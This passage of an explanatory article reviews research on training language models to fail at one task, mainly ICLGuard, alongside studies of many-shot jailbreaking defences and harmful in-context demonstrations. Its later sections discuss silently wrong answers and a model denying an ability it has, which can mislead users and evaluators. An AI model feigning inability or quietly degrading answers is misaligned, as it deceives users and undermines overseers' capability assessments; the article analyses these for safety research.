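This argument gives an owner good reason not to rely on general safety training to block the tweets, but little reason to worry about propaganda, which most people would agree is harmful.

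### What the ICLGuard comparison tested

Si and colleagues base their claim on an experiment with classification tasks. They used LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model with 13 billion weights that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned for alignment. Each test prompt contained 16 demonstrations and one new item to label. The target task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The non-target tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative, sort questions into six types by the kind of answer needed, such as a person or a number, and sort news articles into four topics. Each task had 100 test items.

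They compared three ways of training a LoRA adapter to block the target task. For SFT, they followed each financial prompt with a random wrong label. For DPO, they made a random wrong label the preferred answer and the correct label the rejected one. ICLGuard, their own method, suppresses all the labels and adds two loss terms to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after each kind of training.

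| | Financial sentiment (target) | Film reviews | Question type | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| Original model | 80% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| ICLGuard | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| SFT | 21% | 82% | 59% | 26% |
| DPO | 3% | 41% | 43% | 22% |

All three methods stopped the model from doing the target task, but SFT and DPO also damaged tasks it was supposed to keep. The model did no better than guessing on news topics after either one, and on film reviews after DPO. With 100 items, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so ICLGuard and SFT are effectively tied on film reviews. The 56-point gap on news topics is far too large to be sampling error.

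Si and colleagues also measured perplexity on ordinary text. After SFT, it rose from 11 to about 324 on news articles and became infinite on two other collections because the model gave some of their words practically no chance of appearing. After DPO, perplexity hardly changed, rising by less than 5% on film reviews and by even less in absolute terms elsewhere. An owner who checked only perplexity would therefore have missed that the DPO model had lost much of its accuracy on three tasks that nobody wanted to block.

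The comparison was uneven because ICLGuard's training included extra text that taught the model what to preserve, while the training for SFT and DPO did not. When Si and colleagues removed the two preserving terms from ICLGuard, its accuracy fell to 59% on film reviews, 32% on question types and 23% on news topics, about as low as DPO's. They also compressed the model to 4 bits per weight for SFT and DPO, but don't describe doing so for ICLGuard. The poor selectivity of SFT and DPO therefore reflects what their training data left out more than the methods themselves.

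Developers who use these methods for alignment normally mix in ordinary prompts, but Xue and colleagues' result with the maths problems shows that the choice of prompts matters.

Si and colleagues used SFT and DPO to teach wrong answers about financial news, with training prompts that already contained demonstrations. Their results show that these methods can strongly affect in-context learning when the training covers it. But the experiment didn't involve human values. They didn't train a model to refuse harmful requests and then test whether it still refused when the prompt contained demonstrations. The results therefore don't show whether ordinary alignment fine-tuning, which mostly uses plain requests, would carry over to such prompts.

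### Why 3% is a worse block than 31%

DPO's 3% accuracy, which looks like the most complete block in the table, is only possible if the model can still tell which answer is right. On a true-or-false test, a student who knows nothing gets about half the answers right, so a student who gets every answer wrong must know them all. With three labels, a wrong answer reveals less, but an answer that is wrong 97% of the time still rules out one of the three.

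Mutual information measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the correct label. If the three labels are equally common and the errors fall evenly on the two wrong ones, a model with accuracy $a$ provides

$$I=\log_2 3+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{2}$$

bits of information per answer. The original model, with 80% accuracy, provides 0.66 bits. ICLGuard leaves 0.002 bits, SFT 0.05 and DPO 0.42. By this measure, the DPO model still gives away almost two thirds as much about the correct label as the original did.

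DPO produced this result because it trained the model to make the correct label less likely on every prompt, which required the model to keep identifying that label. Si and colleagues count accuracy close to random guessing as success. By that standard, ICLGuard did best on the target task as well as on the others.

### Evidence from models with safety training

More recent studies come closer to testing the claim because they use models that have already learned to refuse. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) examined whether harmless demonstrations, each an ordinary question with a helpful answer, affect how a model responds to a harmful request. They mixed these with harmful demonstrations, varied the number of each, and measured how often the model complied with 1,404 harmful requests.

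The harmless demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to comply, made GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely to comply, and had no detectable effect on OLMo-3.1-32B. GPT-OSS-20B refused most requests whatever the mixture, and Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it on prompts with harmful demonstrations. If so, at least one company's safety training already includes more than plain requests.

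The developers of OLMo publish versions of the model from different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage that made the difference. After SFT, additional harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, as if it had learned helpfulness and safety as a single behavior. This effect disappeared after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, reduced compliance further, and the effect did not return.

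One possible reason is that DPO trains on the contrast between good and bad answers, and SFT does not. The result comes from one family of models, and Dai and Patel do not establish what changed inside those models. Still, it is evidence against the general claim that alignment methods fail when a prompt contains demonstrations. DPO removed an unwanted effect of demonstrations here, although it had the worst selectivity in the ICLGuard comparison.

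Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tried to fix this by adding demonstrations to the safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 training examples. Some contained demonstrations of bad behaviour followed by a proper response, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples. They also tested input cleaning, in which the company running the model strips the user's text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns. This makes the demonstrations look less like the model's own earlier answers.

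Other models judged whether the responses were appropriate. On the longest prompts, one judge rated 56% of the original model's responses to a collection of harmful questions as appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. On two collections not used in training, the share rated appropriate rose from 71% to 99% and from 79% to 96%.

Input cleaning alone worked almost perfectly on harmful questions, but the judge approved only 27% of responses when demonstrations encouraged the model to insult the user. Combining cleaning with fine-tuning raised this to 99%.

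This result is more encouraging than earlier work by Cem Anil and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning made a model more resistant at first but did not reduce the effect of each further demonstration. Ackerman and Panickssery did reduce that effect, which they attribute to including cleaned prompts in the training data. Without these, the model did not generalise beyond the formats it had trained on. This fits the argument about plain requests, since the model's refusals did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of prompt and training on those kinds largely solved the problem. However, Ackerman and Panickssery's prompts were at most 8,192 tokens long, so the result may not hold for the much longer prompts that current models accept.

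The training did not damage in-context learning in general. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labeling the digits in strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, a task it had to work out from examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. But it did worse in long, ordinary conversations, where one judge preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this difference.

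In both studies, the models had already learned to refuse the kinds of harmful requests used, and the researchers wanted those refusals to hold when prompts contained demonstrations. Propaganda may partly fit this description, if a model refuses to write it when a user asks openly. But models have no existing refusal to translate, so an owner who wants to block translation has to create the block from scratch.

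## How can a model be trained to fail at one task when it is shown examples?

Building a block from scratch means training a model to fail at a task it does well while preserving its other abilities. Researchers did this with image classifiers three years before Si and colleagues tried it on a language model.

### Controlling the data instead of the user

A company can control who uses its model by encrypting the weights, so that only customers with a key can run it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, pointed out that a customer with the key can still use the model on any data. They proposed restricting which data the model works on instead, an approach called applicability authorization that Si and colleagues later adopted. Their example was a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and doesn't want it to work for teenagers.

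Wang and colleagues tested their method, non-transferable learning, on images of digits from two collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and USPS contains digits that the US Postal Service scanned from envelopes. After ordinary training on MNIST, a model read 98.9% of MNIST digits and 86.4% of USPS digits correctly. After non-transferable learning, it still read 97.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 14.5% of USPS digits, where guessing would get 10% right.

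The method rewards mistakes on the unwanted images:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{wanted}}-\min\big(\beta,\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unwanted}}\,d\big)$$

The two losses on the right measure the model's errors on each collection, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the collections internally, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Training lowers the errors on MNIST and raises those on USPS. Without the limit $\beta$, training could keep reducing the total by making the errors on USPS ever worse instead of lowering those on MNIST.

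For applicability authorization, Wang and colleagues added a faint pattern of pixels, or patch, to the permitted images and trained the model to fail on everything else. The model then recognized 98.5% of MNIST digits with the patch and 11.6% without it.

Si and colleagues reversed this default. Their guarded model, which is the original model plus a small trained module, should work on everything except the target task. This suits a general-purpose model, because no owner could mark all the permitted text in advance. It also makes training harder, because the owner of a language model has to protect an unlimited number of tasks and can't collect examples of them all, whereas Wang and colleagues had a fixed set of images to protect.

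Other researchers still work on controlling what each user can access. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to work out what it is permitted to do before it answers or acts. An owner who wants to keep adult material from teenagers would need to control both who uses the model and which tasks it performs.

### What the guarded model should do

Si and colleagues set three requirements. When a prompt contains demonstrations and data from the target task, the guarded model should give incorrect probabilities for the labels. When the demonstrations come from any other task, its probabilities should stay close to the original model's. When a prompt has no demonstrations, the model should behave as it did before.

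The exemption for prompts without demonstrations also applies to the target data, so a model that met all three requirements perfectly would still do the target task for a user who asked without giving examples. That is acceptable to an owner who objects only to in-context learning on certain data, but an owner who objects to the task itself would need a further block.

### Building the training prompts

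Si and colleagues found that 100 labelled sentences were enough to block the financial news task. They drew 40 different sets of 16 demonstrations and paired each set with each sentence to make 4,000 training prompts.

Every prompt also needs an output for the model to learn. A random wrong label would be the simplest choice, but training a model to be certain of a wrong answer distorts it badly, as their comparison with SFT showed. They instead took the original model's probabilities for the next token and set the entries for the labels to zero. Here is an example with a vocabulary of six tokens:

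| Next token | Original probability | Labels set to zero | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| up | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Training pushes the guarded model towards the last column but never gets it all the way there, so each label keeps a tiny probability, perhaps 0.0004 for "positive", 0.0005 for "neutral" and 0.0003 for "negative". Software that compares only the three labels would output "neutral", even though the model gives more than 99.8% of the probability to other tokens.

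This target doesn't favour any particular wrong label. It pushes each label down in proportion to its current probability, so the leading label falls fastest and the labels' probabilities move closer together. Which label ends up slightly ahead should have little to do with the right answer, so accuracy should settle near random guessing, instead of far below it as with DPO.

The owner also needs prompts for all the other tasks. Si and colleagues had the original model generate random texts to stand in for them. They arranged these texts into prompts with 16 randomly labeled demonstrations and recorded the original model's probabilities for the next token. The labels needn't be correct, because the guarded model only has to copy the original's predictions. A separate set of generated texts, without demonstrations, represents ordinary use.

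Generated text might even replace the 100 target examples. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used a model's own answers to programming questions to train away its ability to program. The model's score on one programming test fell to zero, but it could still solve maths problems. An owner who had only the forbidden questions, from usage logs for example, could try something similar.

### The three losses

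The original weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and training changes only a LoRA adapter $\phi$. Write $P_i$ for the guarded model's probability for token $i$, $z_t$ for a prompt from the target task, $\hat{y}$ for the original probabilities with the labels set to zero, $z_s$ for a stand-in prompt, and $y$ for the original model's unchanged probabilities on it. The disable loss and the maintenance loss are

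$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\sum_i \hat{y}_i\log P_i(z_t;\theta,\phi),\qquad \mathcal{L}_M=-\sum_i y_i\log P_i(z_s;\theta,\phi)$$

The disable loss falls as the model assigns less probability to the labels on target prompts. The maintenance loss protects in-context learning on other tasks, and is lowest when the guarded model exactly matches the original model's probabilities.

The utility loss protects ordinary use:

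$$\mathcal{L}_U=\lVert h'-h\rVert_2$$

Here $h'$ and $h$ are the guarded and original models' internal representations of a text without demonstrations, taken from every second layer. Si and colleagues did not train the model to predict the text itself because they expected it to overfit such a small collection. The total loss is the unweighted sum $\mathcal{L}_D+\mathcal{L}_M+\mathcal{L}_U$, and training passes over the data 20 times.

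All three parts are quantities to minimise, unlike in Wang and colleagues' method. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of research on image classifiers, reports that training towards a chosen wrong output converges more reliably than training to maximise error.

### Results on four tasks

Si and colleagues blocked each of their four classification tasks in turn on LLaMA-13B. Each row after the first shows the accuracy of a separate guarded model on all four tasks.

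| Blocked task | Financial sentiment | Film reviews | Question type | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| Financial sentiment | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 71% | 41% | 68% | 88% |
| Question type | 76% | 93% | 13% | 89% |
| News topic | 62% | 92% | 71% | 21% |

The score on the blocked task always fell close to that of random guessing, which would be 33%, 50%, 17% and 25% respectively. Blocking question types barely lowered scores on the other tasks, but blocking financial sentiment lowered the film review score by 13 points, and blocking film reviews lowered the financial sentiment score by 9. Si and colleagues think this is because the two tasks share labels, so suppressing "positive" and "negative" in one also suppresses them in the other.

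Shared labels can't be the whole explanation. The largest side effect in the table is an 18-point fall on the financial sentiment task after news topics were blocked, and those two tasks share no labels. Their text is similar, since both use news and one of the four topics is business. An appendix also lists the film-review labels as "terrible" and "good", so the two sentiment tasks may not have shared label words at all. If similar text matters as much as shared labels, a model's owner should expect the most damage on the permitted tasks whose subject is closest to that of the blocked task.

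### What each loss contributes

To see whether they needed all three losses, Si and colleagues blocked financial sentiment with different combinations.

| Losses used | Financial sentiment (blocked) | Film reviews | Question type | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable only | 28% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Disable and maintenance | 31% | 44% | 61% | 61% |
| Disable and utility | 30% | 61% | 17% | 20% |
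| All three | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |

The disable loss alone blocks the task, but it also teaches the model to suppress labels in almost any prompt with demonstrations. Adding the maintenance loss restores much of the accuracy on question types and news topics, but not on film reviews, where accuracy fluctuated throughout training. Si and colleagues suggest that the two losses conflict on film reviews. Adding the utility loss raised film-review accuracy from 44% to 80%, which is surprising because that loss involves no demonstrations. Perhaps keeping the internal representations near their original values limits the sweeping changes the adapter can make.

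The utility loss has a much clearer effect on ordinary text. Si and colleagues measured this effect by the change in perplexity, which they define as the original model's perplexity minus the guarded model's. Their results use the opposite order, so a positive change means that the model got worse. For example, with the disable loss alone, they report a change of +48.89 on news articles, where the original perplexity was 11.25. Their formula would give the guarded model a perplexity of −37.64, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so it must have been 60.14.

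With all three losses, perplexity changed by less than 0.03 on four of the five text collections. On film reviews it fell by about 2, from 405. The disable and utility losses together did almost as well on perplexity, even though they reduced the model's accuracy on question types and news topics to about the level of guessing. As with DPO, an owner who checked only perplexity would have missed this damage.

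A later theoretical result suggests why so much depends on the stand-in prompts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analysed a simplified transformer and found that adding a loss on prompts with demonstrations during fine-tuning mainly strengthens in-context learning on the task in those prompts, and weakens it on tasks outside the training. The paper is about teaching a task, not blocking one, but the maintenance loss also uses prompts with demonstrations, so it may likewise protect mainly tasks similar to those in its prompts.

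Si and colleagues' tests support this. When they used real film reviews instead of generated text, accuracy on film reviews didn't fall. An owner couldn't use real text for every permitted task, but can make the training prompts more varied. With 10 sets of demonstrations instead of 40, the guarded model scored 46% on film reviews, and with 80 sets it scored 90%. Keeping only generated texts that differed in meaning from the target data also helped, depending on how they measured the difference. The best versions lost 9 or 10 points on film reviews instead of 13, and nothing on news topics.

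The same versions reduced accuracy on financial sentiment to about 15%, which Si and colleagues count as a further improvement on 31%, although it is not an improvement by their own standard of random guessing. Like the DPO model, these versions may have kept some information about the right label, or they may mostly give a label that is rare in the test set.

Lee and colleagues also found that changing all the attention weights can harm in-context learning, while changing only the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head passes on, preserves it. Si and colleagues' adapter changes both the value matrices and the matrices that direct attention. Restricting it to the value matrices might reduce the side effects but could also weaken the block.

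### Other models and several targets

Si and colleagues blocked the financial sentiment task in LLaMA models of three sizes and in two other models with 13 billion weights, OPT and Cerebras. The results varied considerably between models.

| Model | Financial sentiment (blocked) | Film reviews | Question type | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 77% → 51% | 95% → 92% | 80% → 77% | 89% → 85% |
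| LLaMA-13B | 80% → 31% | 93% → 80% | 70% → 68% | 90% → 82% |
| LLaMA-30B | 83% → 31% | 95% → 91% | 92% → 92% | 91% → 91% |
| OPT-13B | 73% → 17% | 93% → 86% | 56% → 59% | 78% → 30% |
| Cerebras-13B | 55% → 31% | 89% → 81% | 41% → 40% | 77% → 37% |

The block was only partial in the smallest LLaMA model. In the largest, it was complete and had the smallest side effects. This is encouraging for owners of bigger models, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

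On OPT and Cerebras, the method failed its second requirement. Accuracy on news topics fell by 48 points in one and 40 in the other, leaving OPT barely better than guessing. Si and colleagues nonetheless describe overall performance as comparable to the original. They suggest that these models were sensitive because the news articles resemble the models' pretraining text, but they didn't test this. Settings that work on one model may not work on another of the same size.

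Blocking several tasks at once went better. One adapter reduced the score on financial sentiment to 16% and on film reviews to 41%, while lowering scores on the other tasks by only 3 points each. Another also blocked news topics, reducing that score to 19%, and changed the score on question types only slightly. Three tasks are still far fewer than a large company might want to block.

Si and colleagues also tested the block on prompts formatted differently from those used in training. Accuracy on financial sentiment stayed at or below 52%, compared with 80% for the original model and 33% for random guessing.

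### How much can 100 test items show?

Each accuracy comes from 100 test items. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ items is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=100$ this is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A comparison of two scores combines the errors of both:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

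The fall on film reviews from 93% to 80% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 4 to 22 points. The side effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The fall on question types from 70% to 68% has a standard error of 6.5 points. That is consistent with anything from an 11-point gain to a 15-point loss, so it doesn't show that the block left the task unharmed. Measuring such a difference to within 2 points would take about 4,100 items.

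These formulas treat the two scores as independent. Testing both models on the same items would normally make the comparison more precise, but calculating the gain requires each model's answers to the individual items. The main effect is secure either way, because the 49-point fall is more than eight times its standard error.

The choice of demonstrations adds another uncertainty. Si and colleagues tried several random sets for each task and kept the one with the highest accuracy. This makes the original model look better than it would with an average set, and each result depends on one favourable set. Repeating the tests with many sets would have been more informative.

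The five models are also old, and none was trained to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or reason at length before answering, as current models are. It is unknown whether the block would hold in a model that reasons first. The disable loss changes only the probabilities at the point where the label would come, and such a model might work out the sentiment of a sentence in its own words before then.

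### A wrong answer or an open refusal

Whether a user would notice the block depends on how they read the answer. Someone who lets the model write freely would probably see a stray word such as "the" where a label should be. A program that picks the most probable label would return a wrong one, and a bank or researcher using it might never find out. Si and colleagues assume that users can see all of the model's probabilities. Such users could notice that every label had a probability near zero, so the method doesn't reliably hide the block from someone determined to misuse the model. It is more likely to mislead people who don't suspect anything.

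Large AI companies have committed to more openness than this. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it isn't helping with all or part of a task, though it need not give its reasons. Anthropic explicitly rules out Claude giving worse work while implying that it is the best Claude can do. OpenAI promises further transparency in its *Model Spec* (2025) when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour, for instance because of local laws.

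Silent failure also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that agreed it could draw a cat out of text characters but denied having that ability when the subject was a bomb. Developers test what a model can do to decide which safeguards it needs, so hidden abilities could lead them to underestimate the danger. An evaluator who tested a guarded model without knowing about the adapter would make the same kind of mistake.

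A score alone may not show how a model has failed. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) study attempts to stop models from repeating particular narratives. They warn that a lower score might come from refusals, empty answers or endless repetition. They want a model that produces less of the unwanted narrative but can still answer the prompt.

Open refusal can be at least as selective as silent failure. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) compares a silent and an open way to block a skill without training, such as solving maths problems, programming in Python or understanding one of seven languages. The silent method moves the activity of individual neurons from values typical of the blocked skill towards values typical of a skill to be kept.

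For the open method, they recorded the activity of a layer's neurons on examples of the blocked skill and calculated each neuron's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A new prompt counts as using the skill if every neuron's activity $v_i$ falls within a certain range:

$$\mu_i-\alpha\sigma_i<v_i<\mu_i+\alpha\sigma_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

The model then stops and shows the message "Your query is not valid." The number $\alpha$ sets the width of the range. In the last layer of one model, a value between 15 and 20 made the range include all the maths problems and none of the programming problems.

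In models with up to 70 billion weights, the open method usually reduced performance on the blocked skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. The silent method was less selective, and using it to block German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic noticeably damaged at least one other language. Li, Sun and Weng attribute the difference to the open method checking all the neurons together, so that prompts outside the range pass through unchanged.

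They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so average performance may be worse. They also have no automatic way to choose $\alpha$, and they set out to block skills in general, not in-context learning in particular. Still, their results suggest that an owner doesn't have to give wrong answers to keep other tasks working. The message could be more honest, because the query is valid and the owner has decided not to answer it.

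### Who can remove the block

Because the adapter is separate from the frozen weights, an owner can remove a block that turns out to be too broad, or load different adapters for different customers. For example, a service could use an adapter on teenagers' accounts but not adults' accounts.

The same property limits the protection, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the adapter. This doesn't matter while the model stays on the company's own servers, but an owner who publishes the weights can't make others keep the block. Merging the adapter into the weights would achieve little if the original model can already be downloaded.

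Building the block into the weights from the start isn't reliable either. Hong, Xiang and Liu tested five methods of non-transferable learning on image classifiers and found that none fully withstood further training. ICLGuard is therefore better suited to a model that people can reach only through the owner's service.

Hong, Xiang and Liu cite ICLGuard in passing but didn't test it. There seems to be no replication or direct extension of it from 2025 or 2026, so the figures for all five models still come from a single group. Some of those figures are wrong. For Cerebras, Si and colleagues report a fall of 56 points on financial sentiment, although the model's accuracy started at only 55%. Rerunning the experiments on a current model, with thousands of test items and many sets of demonstrations, would settle most of the doubts about the classification results.

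## Does that training also work when the task is to write text?

Si and colleagues designed their method for classification, where an owner knows every possible answer and can suppress each one. They then tried it on text generation. They gave propaganda as an example of what an owner might want to prevent, but they tested the method by blocking translation from English to German. They used LLaMA-13B again, with sentences from WMT19, a collection of texts and translations for a 2019 machine translation conference.

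Translation is easier to study than propaganda because each test sentence comes with a reference translation, which experimenters can use to train the block and to score the result.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Two good translators rarely write the same sentence, so Si and colleagues couldn't just count correct answers. They used BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 because human evaluation was slow and expensive, as *TensorBLEU* (2025) recounts.

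Let $p_n$ be the share of the translation's $n$-word runs that also appear in the reference. A repeated run counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a translation can't score well by repeating a common word. If the translation has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

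Suppose the sentence is "My sister has lived in Hamburg for three years" and the reference is "Meine Schwester wohnt seit drei Jahren in Hamburg". A model writes "Meine Schwester lebt seit drei Jahren in Hamburg", which uses another common verb for "lives". Seven of its eight words match, along with five of its seven two-word runs, three of its six three-word runs and two of its five four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so the score is

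$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4}=\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.59$$

or 59 out of 100, for a translation with nothing wrong with it. "Seit drei Jahren lebt meine Schwester in Hamburg" is also good German, but it shares no four-word run with the reference. Then $p_4$ is zero, and so is the whole score.

Such zeros matter less when an experimenter pools the counts from many sentences before calculating the score. In an example from the documentation of NLTK, the Python toolkit that Si and colleagues used, the same two sentences score 59.2 when pooled and 62.2 when averaged. NLTK also offers several ways to replace the zeros with small values. Si and colleagues don't state which options they chose. According to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), differences in settings often change scores by more than the improvements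 reported for new methods. Si and colleagues' scores are therefore more informative when compared with one another than with those in other papers.

### Choosing what to suppress

For classification, Si and colleagues trained the guarded model to match the original model's probabilities, but with the labels' probabilities set to zero. Translations have no labels, so they applied the same idea to the first tokens of each reference translation, which they describe as setting the tokens' "output logit" to 0.

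A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A token with a logit of 0 still has a nonzero probability, because $e^0=1$. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their logits are 5, 3 and −2, which gives them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. Setting the first logit to 0 still leaves that token with a probability of about 5%. Setting the third logit to 0 instead would make that token more probable. Only a logit of minus infinity gives a probability of zero.

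Si and colleagues probably meant the probability, since that is what they set to zero for classification. If they meant the logit, the training signal was weaker and could sometimes have pushed the model in the wrong direction. "First tokens" could mean one token per translation or several.

They write that this step ensures the guarded model cannot produce the correct translation or even complete the task. But suppressing only the first token makes that particular translation very unlikely without ruling out others. In the Hamburg example, a model that avoids "Meine" can start with "Seit" and still produce a good translation.

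### The scores

The table shows the results before and after Si and colleagues trained the adapter to block translation.

| Task | Original model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Translation with 16 demonstrations (BLEU) | 18.24 | 1.262 |
| Translation on request, no demonstrations (BLEU) | 7.17 | not reported |
| Financial sentiment (accuracy) | 80% | 82% |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 93% | 94% |
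| Question type (accuracy) | 70% | 70% |
| News topic (accuracy) | 90% | 89% |

The translation score fell by 93%, while no classification score changed by more than 2 points. Perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed either. The largest increase was on film reviews, from 405.0 to 405.4.

This block looks more selective than any of those on classification tasks, but the test was also easier to pass. When Si and colleagues blocked a classification task, they tended to damage tasks with similar text or labels. None of the non-target tasks here resembles translation. All four have English inputs and one-word answers, and the text used to measure perplexity is also English. An adapter that stopped the model from writing any German, or from writing more than a word or two after a set of demonstrations, could have produced the same results. To rule out these possibilities, Si and colleagues would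 have needed to test tasks such as translating English into French or summarising German articles.

### What a score near 1 can hide

A BLEU score of 1.262 could come from refusals, nonsense, English text, empty answers or valid translations that begin differently from the reference. Si and colleagues report only the score, without any sample translations.

Refusals are unlikely, because LLaMA-13B had no safety training and the method doesn't train it to refuse. Valid translations with different wording probably don't explain most of the fall either. News sentences are full of names, numbers and set phrases that most translations share, so a set of good translations should score well above 1. But a few good translations could be among the failures. If the test had 100 sentences, like the classification tests, and Si and colleagues averaged the sentence scores, two translations that each scored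 63 would give an average of 1.26 even if the other 98 scored zero.

Empty answers and answers in the wrong language are more plausible, since models without any block also produce them. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) examined both problems in Mixtral 8x7B. With one demonstration, the model always produced a French sentence when translating into French. For Swahili and Wolof, more demonstrations reduced answers in the wrong language but did not eliminate them. At least for French, then, the model could write the language but sometimes failed to identify it as the language required.

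A model can even score below 1.262 and still be able to translate. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) reports that LLaMA-2-13B, a successor to the model Si and colleagues used, scored 0.59 when asked in English to translate into Russian. In one case it answered with a comment about closing an off-topic question, like those on programming forums. When the request was in Russian, still with no demonstrations, the score rose to 22.66, so the English request had failed to elicit an ability the model already had.

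### Demonstrations or the ability itself

Si and colleagues didn't report the guarded model's score on translation without demonstrations, which is the most important missing number. Before the block, the model scored 7.17 when asked in plain words for German translations. The appendix gives only the guarded model's perplexity on the five collections of English text.

If that score stayed near 7, the adapter blocked only translation from demonstrations, which would meet Si and colleagues' third requirement. If it fell to about 1, the adapter affected translation more generally, which would violate that requirement but suit an owner who wants to stop all translation.

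It is unclear from the training method which of these happened. The utility loss, which protects ordinary use, used texts the model generated at random. Few of those would have been requests for a German translation, so the loss did little to protect such requests directly.

Other research suggests that little of a model's ability to translate comes from demonstrations. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes this ability, in models without fine-tuning, to bilingual text that happened to be in their pretraining data. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) altered different parts of the demonstrations and found that the translations mattered most, because they show the model what kind of text to produce, while the source sentences made almost no difference. Giving GPT-3 a similar signal without any sentence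 pairs was competitive with few-shot prompting.

The results for German in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* agree with this. LLaMA-2-13B scored 13.69 with a request in English, 25.91 with one in German and 26.32 with five demonstrations. Changing the language of the request therefore helped almost as much as the demonstrations did. Si and colleagues present the rise from 7.17 to 18.24 as evidence that in-context learning helps with "unseen generative tasks", but it may reflect their request more than what the model had learned. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 21.00 without demonstrations, although on a different test set.

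### From translation to propaganda

The translation result shows that an adapter can disrupt an answer longer than a label when the prompt resembles those the adapter was trained on. An owner who wants to block propaganda needs to disrupt longer answers too, but the method depended on reference translations, and propaganda has no equivalent reference texts.

A propaganda article might begin with the same word as a weather report, such as "The", "In" or the name of a country. Training a model to avoid the first words of 100 propaganda articles would either do nothing useful, because the model could choose another opening, or make it avoid words used in every kind of article. The model's owner could instead suppress every token in the articles, but most of those tokens would also be natural in honest writing, and the model could make the same point in different words.

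In an experiment with GPT-3, Goldstein and colleagues generated three articles on each topic because each one was different, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024). A block that suppressed the wording of one article might leave the other two just as likely.

The same variety makes BLEU useless for measuring success. *AutoMetrics* (2025) warns that BLEU is not designed for tasks with many different acceptable outputs. Two propaganda articles with the same message may share few four-word sequences, so the score could be close to zero both before and after the block.

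Researchers can measure persuasion directly by asking readers whether they agree with each article's claim, as Goldstein and colleagues did in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* This measure is closer to the harm an owner worries about, but it requires thousands of readers. It also can't distinguish propaganda from a good honest argument, which would raise agreement too.

Researchers also have no settled way to tell propaganda from persuasion by its wording. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) drew on three earlier lists to name 22 "propaganda techniques", such as smears and appeals to national feeling. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), a competition for detection software, drew on the same three lists but called its 22 items "persuasion techniques". Its definition of name-calling still refers to the target of a propaganda campaign. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement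 in Large Language Models* (2026) treated slogans, name-calling, emotionally loaded language and appeals to fear as persuasion techniques in tweets and news.

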